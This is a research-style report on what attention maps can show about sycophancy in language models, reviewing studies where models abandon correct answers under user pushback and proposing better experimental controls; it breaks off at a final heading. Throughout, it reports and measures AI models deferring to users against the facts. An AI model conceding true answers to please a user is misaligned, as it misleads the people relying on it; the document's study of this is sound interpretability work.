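# What attention maps can and cannot show about why language models give in to users

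## Sycophancy, attention and the causal claim in dispute

In research on language models, sycophancy is a model's tendency to side with the user against the facts. This report is about cases where the model gives up a correct answer for a wrong one. For example, a user asks which gas makes up most of the Earth's atmosphere, and the model answers nitrogen. The user replies, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The model apologises and changes its answer to oxygen, even though the user gave no reason and named no other gas.

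Some researchers explain such reversals by attention, the mechanism through which a model draws on earlier text or images when it produces its next word. They say the model attended too little to the evidence and too much to the user. They usually support this with an attention map, which shows how much weight the model gave to each part of its input. Whether such maps can support a causal claim depends on what they record and on exactly what the claim is.

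### How often models give in, and to what

*Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) tested three small open models on multiple-choice questions, using the challenge from the atmosphere example and letting them write a full reply before settling on a final answer. The models abandoned between 3.6% and 19.7% of their correct answers, depending on the model and the question set. Commercial models also give in when the user persists. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to play a mistaken user who raises a new objection every turn. On 100 questions that rest on a false premise, GPT-5.6 Terra had failed on 25% by the fifth turn and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 51%. By the twenty-fifth turn, the figures were 65% and 97%. These totals include the 2% and 6% of questions, respectively, that the models got wrong in their first reply, which is ignorance rather than sycophancy.

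The *sycophancy rate* is the share of initially correct answers that become wrong after the user objects. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2025) measure it in *Benchmarking and Mitigating Sycophancy in Medical Vision Language Models* by asking each question without pressure, then adding pressure to the ones the model gets right and counting the changed answers. Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni (2025) use a different denominator in *PARROT*. They report the share of all questions on which a model adopts a false answer from a supposed expert, which ranges from 4% for GPT-5 to 94% for the small model Qwen 2.5-1.5B. Percentages from the two designs are not comparable.

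The *correction rate* is the share of initially wrong answers that become right after the user supplies the right one. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) calls moves towards the truth "progressive" and moves away from it "regressive". Neither rate means much alone. *Have the Vision-Language Models Lost Confidence?* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2024) reports a sycophancy rate of 94.6% and a correction rate of 98.6% for the image model LLaVA-1.5, as one would expect of a model that accepts nearly anything the user proposes. The opposite failure is a model that resists true objections as well as false ones. Any remedy for sycophancy, including one that works on attention, has to rule out this failure.

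Lee gives the arithmetic. If a model starts with accuracy $a$, abandons a share $k$ of its right answers and repairs a share $c$ of its wrong ones, its accuracy changes by

$$\Delta = (1-a)\,c - a\,k.$$

For the model Qwen3-4B on MMLU, a standard set of exam questions, $a$ was 66.0%, $k$ was 13.6% and $c$ was 43.2%, so the challenge raised accuracy by 5.7 points even though it also produced sycophancy. (Lee's $c$ counts repairs after a bare challenge, without the user supplying the answer.)

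User pressure takes two forms. A *stated opinion* names a particular answer, as in "I believe it is B". *Content-free pushback* names none, as in "Are you sure?" The two seem to differ in kind, not just in strength. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, ranked ten frontier models by how far each kind of message moved them. Different wordings of an opposing opinion produced similar rankings (mean correlation 0.82), and so did different polite challenges (0.88), but the correlation between the two groups was −0.01. That correlation rose to 0.65 when the models had to answer yes or no, so part of the separation comes from the answer format. The questions were moral vignettes, scored by whether the model changed its verdict, not whether the verdict was correct.

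Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, found a similar split on factual questions. Naming an answer, true or false, pulled models towards it. A challenge that named no answer unsettled correct answers and repaired almost no wrong ones. This last result seems to conflict with Lee's, probably because the replies differed in length. Tran studied short answers, and when Lee cut Qwen3-4B's replies to 96 tokens, its repair rate on MMLU fell from 43.2% to 12.3%. A mechanism found when the user states an opinion and the model gives a one-letter answer may therefore not apply when the user asks "Are you sure?" and the model replies with a paragraph of reasoning.

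### How a transformer predicts a token

These language models are transformers, the standard architecture for large language models according to *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025). A transformer takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Models that accept images or video also convert patches of the picture into vectors and place them in the same sequence.

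Each token starts as a vector, a long list of numbers. This vector is the starting value of the token's *residual stream*, a running total to which every layer adds its output. Each layer has *attention heads* and an *MLP* (multilayer perceptron, or feedforward layer). Attention heads move information between positions. A head working at the current token reads from the residual streams of earlier tokens and adds what it copies to the current token's stream. The MLP works on one position at a time, computing a new vector from the one already there and adding it to the stream. It can add information that isn't in the text but is stored in the model's weights, the numbers fixed during training.

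After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into one score, called a *logit*, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their total. If "nitrogen" has a logit of 5 and "oxygen" a logit of 3, nitrogen is about 7.4 times as probable. An influence that raises oxygen's logit by 1.5 makes oxygen more probable but still leaves nitrogen ahead, because the increase must exceed 2 to reverse the order.

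The model then appends the chosen token and repeats the whole computation, so its own words become part of its input. When Lee made OLMo-2 7B answer the challenge immediately, with no room for a reply, it never changed its answer. When it could write a full reply, it abandoned 19.7% of its correct answers on the same exam questions, and 80% of its replies opened with a concession such as "You're right". An attention map recorded at the end of the user's message would come before anything that distinguishes those two outcomes.

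### Where a head reads and what it copies

An attention head turns each residual-stream vector into three shorter ones: a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. The query at the current token $i$ and the key at an earlier token $j$ together determine a score, and softmax turns the scores into *attention weights*:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_{m \le i}\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}\right)}.$$

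Here $d$ is the length of the key vector, and the sum runs over every token up to and including the current one. The head then adds up the value vectors in proportion to those weights:

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\,v_j.$$

A last matrix converts $o_i$ to the width of the residual stream, and the head adds the result there.

An attention map shows only the weights $a_{ij}$, which are computed from queries and keys and determine where the head reads. It doesn't show what the head copies, which depends on the value vectors and the output matrix. Two heads with identical maps can therefore push the answer in opposite directions.

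The attention weights of one head at one token always sum to 1, which complicates research on user pressure. If a head reads two tokens, a piece of evidence with a scaled score of 2 and a word of the question with a score of 1, the evidence gets a weight of 0.73. If one token of pushback with a score of 2 is added, the weight on the evidence drops to 0.42, although its own score has not changed. Any added text with a comparable score would have the same effect, hostile or not. How the drop affects the answer depends on the value vectors. A pushback token with a value vector near zero would get 42% of the weight but contribute almost nothing to the head's output.

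Llama-3.1-8B, a small model common in this research, has 32 layers of 32 attention heads each. A map that averages over heads mixes the heads that carry the answer with heads that do unrelated work.

### Cause, intervention, confounder, mediator

One thing is a *cause* of another if changing the first, with everything else kept the same, would change the second or its probability. A record of what happened can support a causal claim only with further assumptions, because the claim is about what would happen if something were changed.

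An *intervention* is a change that the experimenter makes directly to one variable, instead of waiting for it to vary. For example, Huang and Zhang replay a conversation containing the model's earlier answer, once with the user's pushback and once with that line deleted and every other byte the same. The difference in reversals is the effect of the line. Experiments like this leave little doubt that user pressure causes reversals. The dispute is over how it does so inside the model. There too, "establishing causality requires direct intervention", as Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) write in *When Truth Is Overridden*.

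A *confounder* influences both the suspected cause and the outcome, so the two vary together even if neither causes the other. The model's uncertainty is an obvious candidate. Huang and Zhang found that a moderately confident opposing opinion had an effect about 40 percentage points larger on questions where the model gave varying answers than on questions where it always gave the same one. Lee could partly predict which correct answers a model would abandon from its confidence before the challenge. If uncertain questions also produce more scattered attention, low attention to the evidence will accompany reversals even if it does not cause them. Uncertainty does not explain every reversal, though, since Qwen3-4B abandoned 11.3% of the correct answers in which it had at least 90% confidence.

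A *mediator* is an intermediate step through which a cause has its effect. In the attention explanation, attention to the evidence is a mediator between the user's pressure and the model's answer. But the pressure can act through several routes at once. A user who writes "I believe it is oxygen" may reduce the model's attention to the evidence, and the same words may also raise the logit for "oxygen" through a route that doesn't depend on that attention. How much each route contributes has to be measured.

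### The claim, link by link

Xu and colleagues hold a strong version of the attention explanation. In their account of medical image models, the words that apply pressure "hijack" attention from the image, and a prompt that brings the attention back rescues the answer. Li and colleagues likewise blame weak attention to the image in a model's upper layers. Spelled out, the explanation is a chain of four links, each with its own burden of proof:

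| Link | What would establish it |
|---|---|
| User pressure lowers attention to the evidence | Attention weights for the same question with the pressure and with a neutral message of equal length |
| Lower attention reduces the evidence's influence | Lowering those weights directly, with the prompt unchanged, and measuring how much the evidence still moves the logits |
| Reduced influence flips the answer | Weakening the evidence by the amount that pressure does, without the pressure, and checking whether the answer changes |
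| Restoring attention would restore the answer | Returning the weights to their unpressured values while the user's message stays in place |

With attention maps alone, researchers can test only the link from pressure to attention. The experimenter controls the pressure, so a recorded difference in attention is an effect of the message. Attention weights sum to 1, so without the neutral message for comparison, a fall in attention may reflect only a longer prompt.

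To measure the evidence's influence, a researcher can swap the evidence for something else, such as a different image, and see how far the logits move. If the researcher lowers the head's weights on the evidence by hand and the same swap then moves the logits less, attention controls influence in that model. A map showing that attention falls along with accuracy does not establish this, since uncertainty or some other effect of the user's words may cause both.

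Evidence can lose influence and still leave the right answer ahead, as the logit example showed. The answer can also flip even when the evidence keeps its full influence, because the user's message outweighs it. There are signs of this in models that detect the error and agree anyway. Where Tang and colleagues could read a model's written reasoning, the reasoning still contained the correct position when the model gave in, in 50% to 89% of the turns they analysed. Written reasoning may not faithfully record the computation, so this is only suggestive, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model simply stopped using the evidence.

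The restoration link is the one engineers care about, and the easiest to overinterpret. Raising attention to an image well above its normal level might counteract the user's pressure even if the pressure never worked by lowering that attention, so success would not prove that reduced attention made the model give in. The test therefore has to return attention to its level before the pressure. It also has to report the correction rate, since a model that ignored its user altogether would keep its correct answers too.

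The failure of the remedy can also mislead. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes signals that a video model never encoded from signals that it encoded and then overrode. Later attention cannot recover a detail that the encoder missed. Restricting the test to questions that the model first answered correctly removes many such cases, but not those where the model guessed correctly.

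### Evidence in the prompt and knowledge in the weights

All of this assumes that the evidence is in tokens an attention head can read. That is true for a question about an X-ray, a video or an attached document, and a researcher can add up the attention paid to the tokens that contain the evidence. But nothing in the prompt of the atmosphere question supports "nitrogen". The support is in the model's weights, which training fixed before the conversation began, and heads can attend only to tokens.

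Much research on sycophancy uses questions of this second kind. Wang and colleagues gave seven models exam questions together with a false opinion about the answer, and the models agreed with the opinion 63.7% of the time on average. The prompts contained only a question, four options and the opinion. Since they included no evidence tokens, an attention map could not show a model neglecting the evidence.

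The correct answer can appear in the context as an option in a multiple-choice question or in the model's own earlier reply. *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes models answering multiple-choice questions by moving information from the correct option to the final position. A map could show less attention to that option under pressure. But the option is printed beside three false ones in the same format, and the model still needs knowledge in its weights to tell which is correct. Low attention to the correct option might equally result from the model having already turned to another answer. In the case of an earlier reply, once the model has written "nitrogen", that word is available to every later head. It has some value as a record of what the model said before the objection, but it gives no independent reason to believe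 the answer.

Attention still matters in these cases because it carries information that an MLP retrieves at one token to the position where the answer appears. A change in attention could disrupt that transfer, and experiments on the heads involved could detect the disruption. The simple attention explanation, that a model attends less to the evidence and more to what the user says, applies only when the evidence is in the prompt. This is why its main support comes from models that answer questions about images and video.

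## Attention maps recorded while models give in

Sethuraman and colleagues made the most direct comparison of attention with and without user pressure as part of REVEAL, their set of stress tests for video models. They recorded how much three Qwen models attended to a video when the user asked an ordinary question about it and when the user made a false claim about it. All three attended less to the video when the user made the false claim. It is harder to say why, or whether the drop had anything to do with giving in.

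### Less attention to the video

Two of the models are versions of Qwen2-VL-7B: a base model and an instruction-tuned one, which has had further training in following requests. The third is the newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B, also instruction-tuned. For each of 300 videos, the researchers prepared two prompts. One was neutral, such as "How many people are in this video and what are they doing?" In the other, the user professed to have studied the video carefully, asserted something false (three children running together, say) and asked whether the model agreed. At the output token, the researchers added up each head's weights on the video tokens $V$ and averaged over the $H$ heads of the layer:

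$$\alpha^{l} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{j\in V} a^{l,h}_{\mathrm{out},j}.$$

They then subtracted the neutral value from the false-claim value. Averaged over the 28 layers, the difference was −0.019 in the base model and −0.053 and −0.052 in the two instruction-tuned ones. The base model's fall was roughly even across layers. In the instruction-tuned models the first six layers hardly changed, and the difference then grew to about −0.15 by layer 27, the last one. At that point, some 15 percentage points of the output token's attention had moved from the video to other tokens. (The description of the method gives 300 videos, but the summary of this finding refers to "all three videos", which leaves the sample size in some doubt.)

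Instruction tuning was also associated with more agreement. On REVEAL's 2,232 false claims, Qwen2-VL-7B rejected 37.8% as a base model and 29.1% after instruction tuning, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B rejected 29.9%. A model guessing at random would reject half. But these tests have a single turn, so they measure whether a model agrees with a false claim, not whether it abandons an answer it has already given. REVEAL also has no matching test with true claims, so a general tendency to say yes could produce the same scores, as Sethuraman and colleagues acknowledge.

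Under neutral prompts, the base model gave the video 17.7 times as much attention as it gave the user's text. The ratio was 5.6 in the instruction-tuned version and 3.9 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Sethuraman and colleagues call this the video-to-claim ratio and interpret the decline as weaker visual grounding. But a neutral prompt contains no claim, so the ratio compares the video with the words of a question. The instruction-tuned models gave those words about 2.5 times as much attention as the base model did (0.050 against 0.020), as one would expect of models trained to follow instructions. For the matched pair, this increase accounts for most of the fall from 17.7 to 5.6, and attention to the video itself need only have dropped by about a fifth.

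Sethuraman and colleagues call these measurements correlational and write that "reduced attention does not necessarily cause sycophancy". They say that testing for a cause would take an intervention such as attention knockout, which blocks chosen tokens from attending to chosen others. Attention is still their main ground for classing sycophancy as a failure in which the model encodes the visual evidence and later overrides it. They had more evidence for another failure in that class, describing reversed videos as if they ran forwards. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a property from a model's activations, to detect the direction of time. The probes were 73.1% accurate at the vision encoder but only 53.0% accurate by layer 26 (guessing gives 50%). The researchers report no such probe for false claims.

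### Dilution by added text

Call the exponential of a token's score, before softmax divides it by the total, its units of weight. Suppose that a head's evidence tokens hold 60 units and all the older text holds 40, so the evidence gets 60% of the attention. The user now adds a claim worth 50 units. The total rises to 150, and the evidence's share falls to 40%, although its score has not changed and it still outweighs the older text by 3 to 2. This is dilution. If the claim had also made the head less responsive to the evidence, the ratio to the older text would have changed too:

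| | Evidence | Older text | User's claim | Evidence's share | Evidence ÷ older text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the claim | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% | 1.5 |
| Claim added, other scores unchanged | 60 | 40 | 50 | 40% | 1.5 |
| Claim added, evidence score also lowered | 30 | 40 | 50 | 25% | 0.75 |

Dilution may still affect the answer, because the head now copies a third less from the evidence. But any added text that received as much attention would cause the same drop, so the drop doesn't indicate that disagreement itself has a special effect.

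REVEAL measures a share of this kind, and its prompts differ in length and task as well as pressure. The neutral example has 12 words and the false-claim example has 18. The neutral example asks the model to count people and describe what they are doing, which requires searching the video, while the false-claim example asks "Do you agree?", which the model can answer with one word. Sethuraman and colleagues could have separated dilution from a change in the scores by reporting the video's weight relative to tokens present in both prompts, such as the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede the user's message).

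One of their other experiments suggests that dilution is a serious possibility. It used Qwen2.5-VL-7B and compared a six-word neutral question with a leading prompt of more than 30 words that listed the steps of a recipe. With a real video, the leading prompt lowered attention to the video, averaged over layers, from 16.9% to 9.5%. With an entirely black video, attention fell from 3.5% to 1.6%, which is proportionally a little more. A black screen has no evidence from which the words could have distracted the model. Attention to the real video also declined steadily as the researchers made the prompt more assertive, from 24.6% at the first output token to 21.6%, 20.1% and finally 11.8%. That looks like a dose-response curve, but without the ratio to older text it could equally reflect prompts that carry more weight for other reasons. (In the same experiment they replaced the video with noise,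 which is an intervention on the evidence and a different type of test.)

Zhou, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery in Motion*, met this problem when they measured attention in the video model InternVL-2.5. According to their appendix, they compared two prompts that both applied strong pressure, because a comparison of pressured and unpressured prompts would mostly pick up the general influence of text on visual attention. Their score for a frame $f$ at layer $l$, written $S_{f,l}$, adds up the weights from every text token to every visual token in that frame and averages over heads. The shift score is the average absolute difference between the two prompts over the $N_f$ frames:

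$$\Delta_l = \frac{1}{N_f}\sum_{f}\left|S^{(1)}_{f,l} - S^{(2)}_{f,l}\right|.$$

Across 100 pairs of prompts, attention shifted most in layers 14 to 20, and these shifts shrank when the model received three selected frames instead of evenly spaced ones. Zhou and colleagues infer that these layers are especially sensitive to sycophantic cues.

The measure is too weak to support that conclusion. Because $S$ is a sum over text tokens, it grows with the length of the text. For example, 40 tokens that each put 0.05 of their attention on a frame give a score of 2.0, and 50 such tokens give 2.5, though the attention per token is the same. The absolute value also removes the sign, so a large shift could mean more attention to the video or less. And if both prompts applied pressure, comparing them shows little about the effect of pressure. The main text, however, describes each of the 100 pairs as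 a baseline query and a misleading variant of it. If that description is right, the comparison has the problem that the appendix's method was meant to avoid.

### Heads that read the doubt and the apology

The best-known attention result from a text model comes from *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026), which tested Gemma-3-4B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. After each answer, the user objected without giving a reason: "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" The model gave up 40.7% of its correct answers. Genadi and colleagues trained a linear probe on each head to tell sycophantic replies from others, then compared the attention of the 32 heads whose probes were most accurate with that of the 32 whose probes were least accurate.

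Genadi and colleagues divided each dialogue into five regions: the user's question, the model's first answer, the user's disagreement, the model's apology or concession (such as "You are absolutely right"), and the model's second answer. They then averaged the attention that tokens in the apology and the second answer gave to each region. The heads with the best probes concentrated on the end of the dialogue, especially the user's disagreement and the model's apology, while the heads with the worst probes spread their attention more evenly. They suggest that the heads with the best probes carry the user's disagreement into the second answer, which would explain why steering these heads made the model reverse its answer less often.

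Their measurement starts late, though. Once the model has written "My apologies", it has already conceded, and later tokens can attend to those words without that attention having caused them. A model can also apologize without changing its answer. The researchers give an example in which the steered model tells the user "You are absolutely correct to question me! My apologies" and then repeats its original, correct answer that the T-Rex lived closer in time to humans than to the Stegosaurus. A map of that reply could show plenty of attention to the apology even though the model didn't reverse its answer.

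The way the heads were selected may also affect what the map shows. Genadi and colleagues illustrate their data with a sycophantic and a non-sycophantic dialogue that are identical until the model's second reply. If the rest of the probes' training data looks like this, nothing before that reply can distinguish the two classes, so a probe on a head that attends only to the question would do no better than chance. Ranking heads by probe accuracy would then favour heads that attend to the end of the dialogue, and the map would partly reflect that selection.

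*Sycophantic Anchors* (2026), which studied models that reason at length before answering, compared its probes with classifiers given only the text. A simple test for the word "user" was right in only 50% to 56% of cases, but text classifiers beat the probes by 8.7% on one model, Falcon-H1R. The same comparison on Gemma-3-4B would show how much of the probes' success comes from phrases such as "My apologies".

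Position is another rival explanation. User pushback comes after the evidence and close to the reply, and models often give more weight to nearby text. Xu and colleagues rely on this tendency in VIPER, their remedy for medical image models. VIPER has the model write a neutral summary of the case before it answers, because they expect new text close to the answer to draw attention away from the pressure. If closeness alone can draw attention to a summary, it can also draw attention to a user's objection. The start of the input can attract attention too. In InternVL-2.5, Zhou and colleagues found that the first frame of a video scored on average 2.11 higher than the other frames whether or not it was relevant, and 1.24 higher when the model received only three selected frames. Heads that favour recent tokens would look much like Genadi and colleagues' sycophancy heads, even in a friendly conversation.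 Recording the same 64 heads after "Thanks, could you say that again?" would test this.

### Whether attention tracks the outcome

Genadi and colleagues compare heads with other heads. Under the attention explanation, though, a model should attend differently when it gives in than when it holds out. Their data would allow that comparison. Across all the questions, Gemma-3-4B moved from a correct answer to a wrong one 21% of the time and stayed correct 31% of the time, under the same pushback. If the 32 heads attended equally strongly to the user's doubt in both groups, their attention could not explain why one group reversed. Genadi and colleagues describe their use of attention as "primarily … diagnostic correlation", but in their abstract they go further, describing attention to the user's doubt as "contributing to sycophantic shifts".

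Xu and colleagues offer a different way to compare attention with outcomes, because they measured both under several remedies. In open models including LLaVA and Qwen, they calculated the average weight on each token of the text that applied pressure. It was 0.045 in the initial, unpressured condition and 0.076 under pressure, an increase of 69%. The shift peaked in layers 10 to 25. The baseline is puzzling, since a prompt without pressure has no pressure tokens to average, so some other text must have stood in for them. Setting that aside, all four of the remedies they tried brought the weight most of the way back down. They differed much more in *resistance*, the share of previously reversed answers that stayed correct once the remedy was in place:

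| Remedy | Weight on the pressure text | Average resistance over 16 models |
|---|---|---|
| Role-playing a confident expert | 0.057 | 35.8% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.054 | 24.5% |
| Instruction to focus on the image | 0.053 | 24.9% |
| VIPER | 0.052 | 40.6% |

VIPER has the lowest attention weight on the pressure text and the highest resistance, as Xu and colleagues emphasise. But role-playing has the highest weight of the four and the second-highest resistance. The attention figures come from a few open models and the resistance figures from 16, which weakens the comparison. However, role-playing also ranks second for resistance in LLaVA-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B separately, so its rank is not due to the larger set of models. Resistance also differed between types of pressure that received similar weight. With VIPER in place, the weight on the pressure text was 0.053 for ethical or economic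 appeals and 0.052 for mimicry, yet resistance was 55.0% against the appeals and 17.7% against mimicry.

The reductions in attention to the pressure text can be explained by the tokens the remedies add. Every remedy adds instructions, and step-by-step reasoning and VIPER also make the model write more, so attention is spread over more text. Xu and colleagues argue that step-by-step reasoning fails because the pressure has already captured the model's attention. But in their measurements, step-by-step reasoning undoes 71% of the rise in attention to the pressure text, and VIPER undoes 77%. That difference is probably too small to explain why VIPER works better.

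Xu and colleagues' benchmark also makes it hard to compare the answers models reversed with those they kept, because it includes only questions on which pressure had already changed a model's correct answer. This makes the test demanding, but it removes many of the cases most needed to study attention, those in which a model received the same objection and kept the answer that the image supported.

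### Averages over heads and layers

All three studies of image and video models average over the heads in a layer, which can hide changes in individual heads. In a layer of 32 heads, if one head moves half of its attention from the evidence to the user, the layer's average changes by 0.5/32, or about 0.016. REVEAL's base model showed a mean fall of 0.019. The average doesn't show whether one head changed a lot or every head changed slightly. If one head shifts attention towards the evidence while another shifts it away, the average may not change at all.

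This matters in practice because the heads that pick up a user's opinion may be few. Chen and colleagues traced that step to a sparse set of early heads in text models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and found that the mechanism depends on the form of the user's influence. REVEAL's averages for its instruction-tuned models are nearly flat in the first six layers, but a few early heads could still pick up the claim and pass it on through the residual stream, with a visible change in attention only in later layers. The two studies used different models and tasks, so this is only a possibility, but a map of averages could not rule it out.

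Much of the attention in these averages also goes to tokens that are neither evidence nor opinion. In a separate test of three layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Sethuraman and colleagues found that the system prompt received 52% of the attention at layer 13 and the visual tokens received less than 5%.

The studies also disagree about which layers show the largest shift. It peaks in layers 10 to 25 for Xu and colleagues and in layers 14 to 20 for Zhou and colleagues, while in REVEAL's instruction-tuned models it is largest at the end of the network. The studies measured different models with different formulas, so each result may correctly describe the models tested. Together, they do not yet identify a common set of layers where the shift away from the evidence occurs.

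### A better comparison

REVEAL contains the materials for a much better observational test. To produce each false claim, Sethuraman and colleagues had a model write a true statement about the video and then change one detail, such as turning a glass table into a wooden one. A researcher could present both statements with the same video, the same confident introduction and the same request for agreement. The two prompts would then be almost identical in length, position, wording and task. If attention to the video fell equally for true and false claims, the model would be responding to being told something, whether or not it was right. A neutral message of the same length would serve as a baseline.

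To study reversals after pushback, researchers should compare correct answers that the model abandons with correct answers that it keeps. The model's confidence before the objection should be similar in both groups, so that uncertainty doesn't confound the comparison. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (Sun, Lu et al., 2026) contrasts outcomes in this way, but it examines groups of internal features rather than attention. Sycophantic and normal responses differed more in features that the paper associates with control of behaviour than in those it associates with representing facts. Applying the same contrast to attention would reveal more about reversals than any comparison between two sets of heads.

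The time of measurement matters just as much. A map recorded at the end of the user's message comes before any apology, so an apology cannot affect it. But if the model sometimes reverses its answer and sometimes keeps it when given exactly the same conversation, the map is identical in both cases, because chance enters only when the model picks its words. The map can therefore at most help predict how likely a reversal is. To find where two replies diverge, a researcher has to follow attention through the reply and mark when the model starts to favour the user's answer. *Sycophantic Anchors* shows that this is feasible for reasoning models. Its probes could estimate how far a model leaned towards the user's suggestion at each step, and in the best case they accounted for 74% of the variation.

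The results should then cover each head separately and give the evidence's share of attention, its raw scores, and its ratio to older text. If researchers choose the heads by looking at the data, they should choose them on one set of dialogues and measure them on another. A study with all these controls would still be observational, but it would remove the rival explanations that come from the prompts. A null result would count against the attention explanation, because a loss of attention could hardly be what separates reversed answers from held ones if the evidence received the same attention from each head in both.

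### What maps do well

An attention map accurately records how much weight a head gives each token, and this can sometimes rule something out, because a head cannot copy anything directly from a token to which it gives no weight. Sethuraman and colleagues found that attention between separate groups of frames was exactly zero in all 32 layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's vision encoder, because the encoder's design blocks it. They concluded that the encoder could not relate details across those groups, which a fall in attention from 30% to 15% would not have justified. When they tested this with drawings of connected points, the model traced lines within a group of frames but never the line that crossed between groups, even when they made it ten times as thick.

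When attention weights are above zero, maps are useful for deciding where to intervene. A model of Llama-3.1-8B's size has 1,024 heads, and testing each one on every type of token would be slow. Genadi and colleagues' map narrows the search in Gemma-3-4B to 32 heads and two parts of the dialogue. REVEAL's map narrows it to the later layers of instruction-tuned Qwen models. A researcher could block attention from the output token to the user's claim in those layers and see whether the model still agrees with the claim.

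## Theory: why an attention weight is not a measure of influence

A fall in attention to a video, like the one in REVEAL, doesn't necessarily reduce the video's influence, and the video can also lose influence without any change in the attention map. Several properties of transformers make this possible, starting with the vectors that a head copies.

### What a head adds to the residual stream

A head multiplies its weighted sum of value vectors by an output matrix, written $W_O$ here. Multiplying each value vector separately and adding afterwards gives the same result:

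$$\Big(\sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,v_j\Big)W_O=\sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,\tilde v_j,\qquad \tilde v_j=v_jW_O.$$

The head's addition to the residual stream is therefore a sum with one term per token, and each term is a weight times a transformed value vector. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring a token's contribution by the length of its whole term, $\lVert a_{ij}\tilde v_j\rVert$. Suppose a head gives the first token of the prompt a weight of 0.9 and a piece of evidence a weight of 0.1. If their transformed vectors have lengths of 0.1 and 5, the first token contributes 0.09 and the evidence 0.5, which is the reverse of their order in the attention map.

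Kobayashi and colleagues measured these lengths in BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions. Rare words tended to have longer vectors than common ones (rank correlation 0.75), but attention weights were almost uncorrelated with rarity (0.06). So the name of a disease would probably contribute more than the word "the" at equal attention weight.

Direction matters as well as length. The model obtains an answer's logit by comparing the final residual vector with a fixed vector $u$ for that answer. Leaving aside a rescaling step just before this comparison, the term from token $j$ directly changes the gap between the logits of "nitrogen" and "oxygen" by

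$$\Delta_j=a_{ij}\,\tilde v_j\cdot(u_{\text{nitrogen}}-u_{\text{oxygen}}).$$

If the difference between the two answer vectors has length 1, a contribution of length 0.5 widens the gap by 0.5 when it points the same way and by 0.25 when it is 60 degrees off. At a right angle it has no direct effect, and if it points the opposite way it favours oxygen. Attention weights are never negative, so a map cannot show whether a contribution supports or opposes an answer. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) derives the extreme case for a one-layer classifier, where a token's attention weight has no influence, however large it is, if the output layer maps the token's value vector to zero. In a deeper model, such a vector may still affect the answer through later layers.

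*Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Muça Cirone, 2026) estimates how much direction matters in Llama-3.1-8B. It defines a token's contribution as the product of its attention weight, the length of its transformed vector relative to the layer's output, and the cosine of the angle between that vector and the output. For tokens after the first, attention weight alone explained 45% of the variation in contribution, weight and length explained 58%, and weight and direction explained 83%. For the first token, weight alone explained only 8%.

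### Attention sinks

The first token is usually an *attention sink*, a token that receives a large share of attention almost regardless of the text. A head's weights must sum to 1 even when it has nothing useful to copy, and in many models the weight then goes to a marker that opens the sequence. *BOS Summary* (Zhu, Zare Zade et al., 2026) points out that when each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, this marker can attend only to itself, so its vector carries no information about the prompt.

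Sinks also tend to have short value vectors. In BERT, Kobayashi and colleagues found that the more attention the separator token received, the shorter its value vector tended to be (rank correlation −0.69). *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) reports that in five newer open models, the sink's value vector was typically 5% to 30% as long as an ordinary one in the same head. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) tested for content directly by training probes to identify a text's topic from single positions. The probes did no better than chance at the most-attended positions, and the positions where they beat chance received hundreds of times less attention.

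Images contain attention sinks too. In *See What You Are Told*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found image tokens, mostly in the background, that drew heavy attention regardless of which word the model was processing. Blocking attention from the text to these tokens barely affected performance, while blocking it to the same number of random image tokens caused a large drop.

Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, looked for visual sinks in ten newer vision-language models and found strong ones in seven. In four of those (two Qwen3-VL models, InternVL3.5-8B and Pixtral-12B), sinks held 29% to 77% of the attention within the image at the layer where they were strongest, but supplied only 3% to 16% of the length of the attention output. The researchers then edited the sinks' keys so that they no longer attracted attention, but left their value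 vectors unchanged. Accuracy changed by at most three percentage points. The most-attended image token had never been on the object in question before the edit, but was on it in 16% to 72% of images afterward. This was because the sinks no longer outranked the object, not because attention to the object had risen.

Researchers cannot always ignore sinks, because whether attention to a sink matters depends on what the sink holds. Gemma-4, also in the study by Zhang and colleagues, has image sinks with value vectors of ordinary size, and removing them changed its output. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (2025) argues that sinks formed in the vision encoder carry high-level information about the image. Even the empty first token has a function. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that its value vector points slightly against those of other tokens, and that Llama-3.1-8B predicted text steadily worse as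 they shrank this vector. They suggest that it cancels the accumulated noise of many weakly attended tokens. Zhu and colleagues gave the first token content by letting it read the whole prompt at one layer. In four vision-language models, this raised average accuracy by 1.2 to 1.7 points over step-by-step prompting alone.

Some newer designs add another step between weight and contribution. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes gates that can shut off a head's output, so that the head no longer needs a sink. With such a gate, a weight of 0.6 on the evidence may contribute nothing. The same paper notes that only 24 of the 93 layers in the model Kimi K3 use global attention. The other 69 carry information forward in a compressed state of fixed size, which a map of the 24 would not show.

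### Evidence that has already moved

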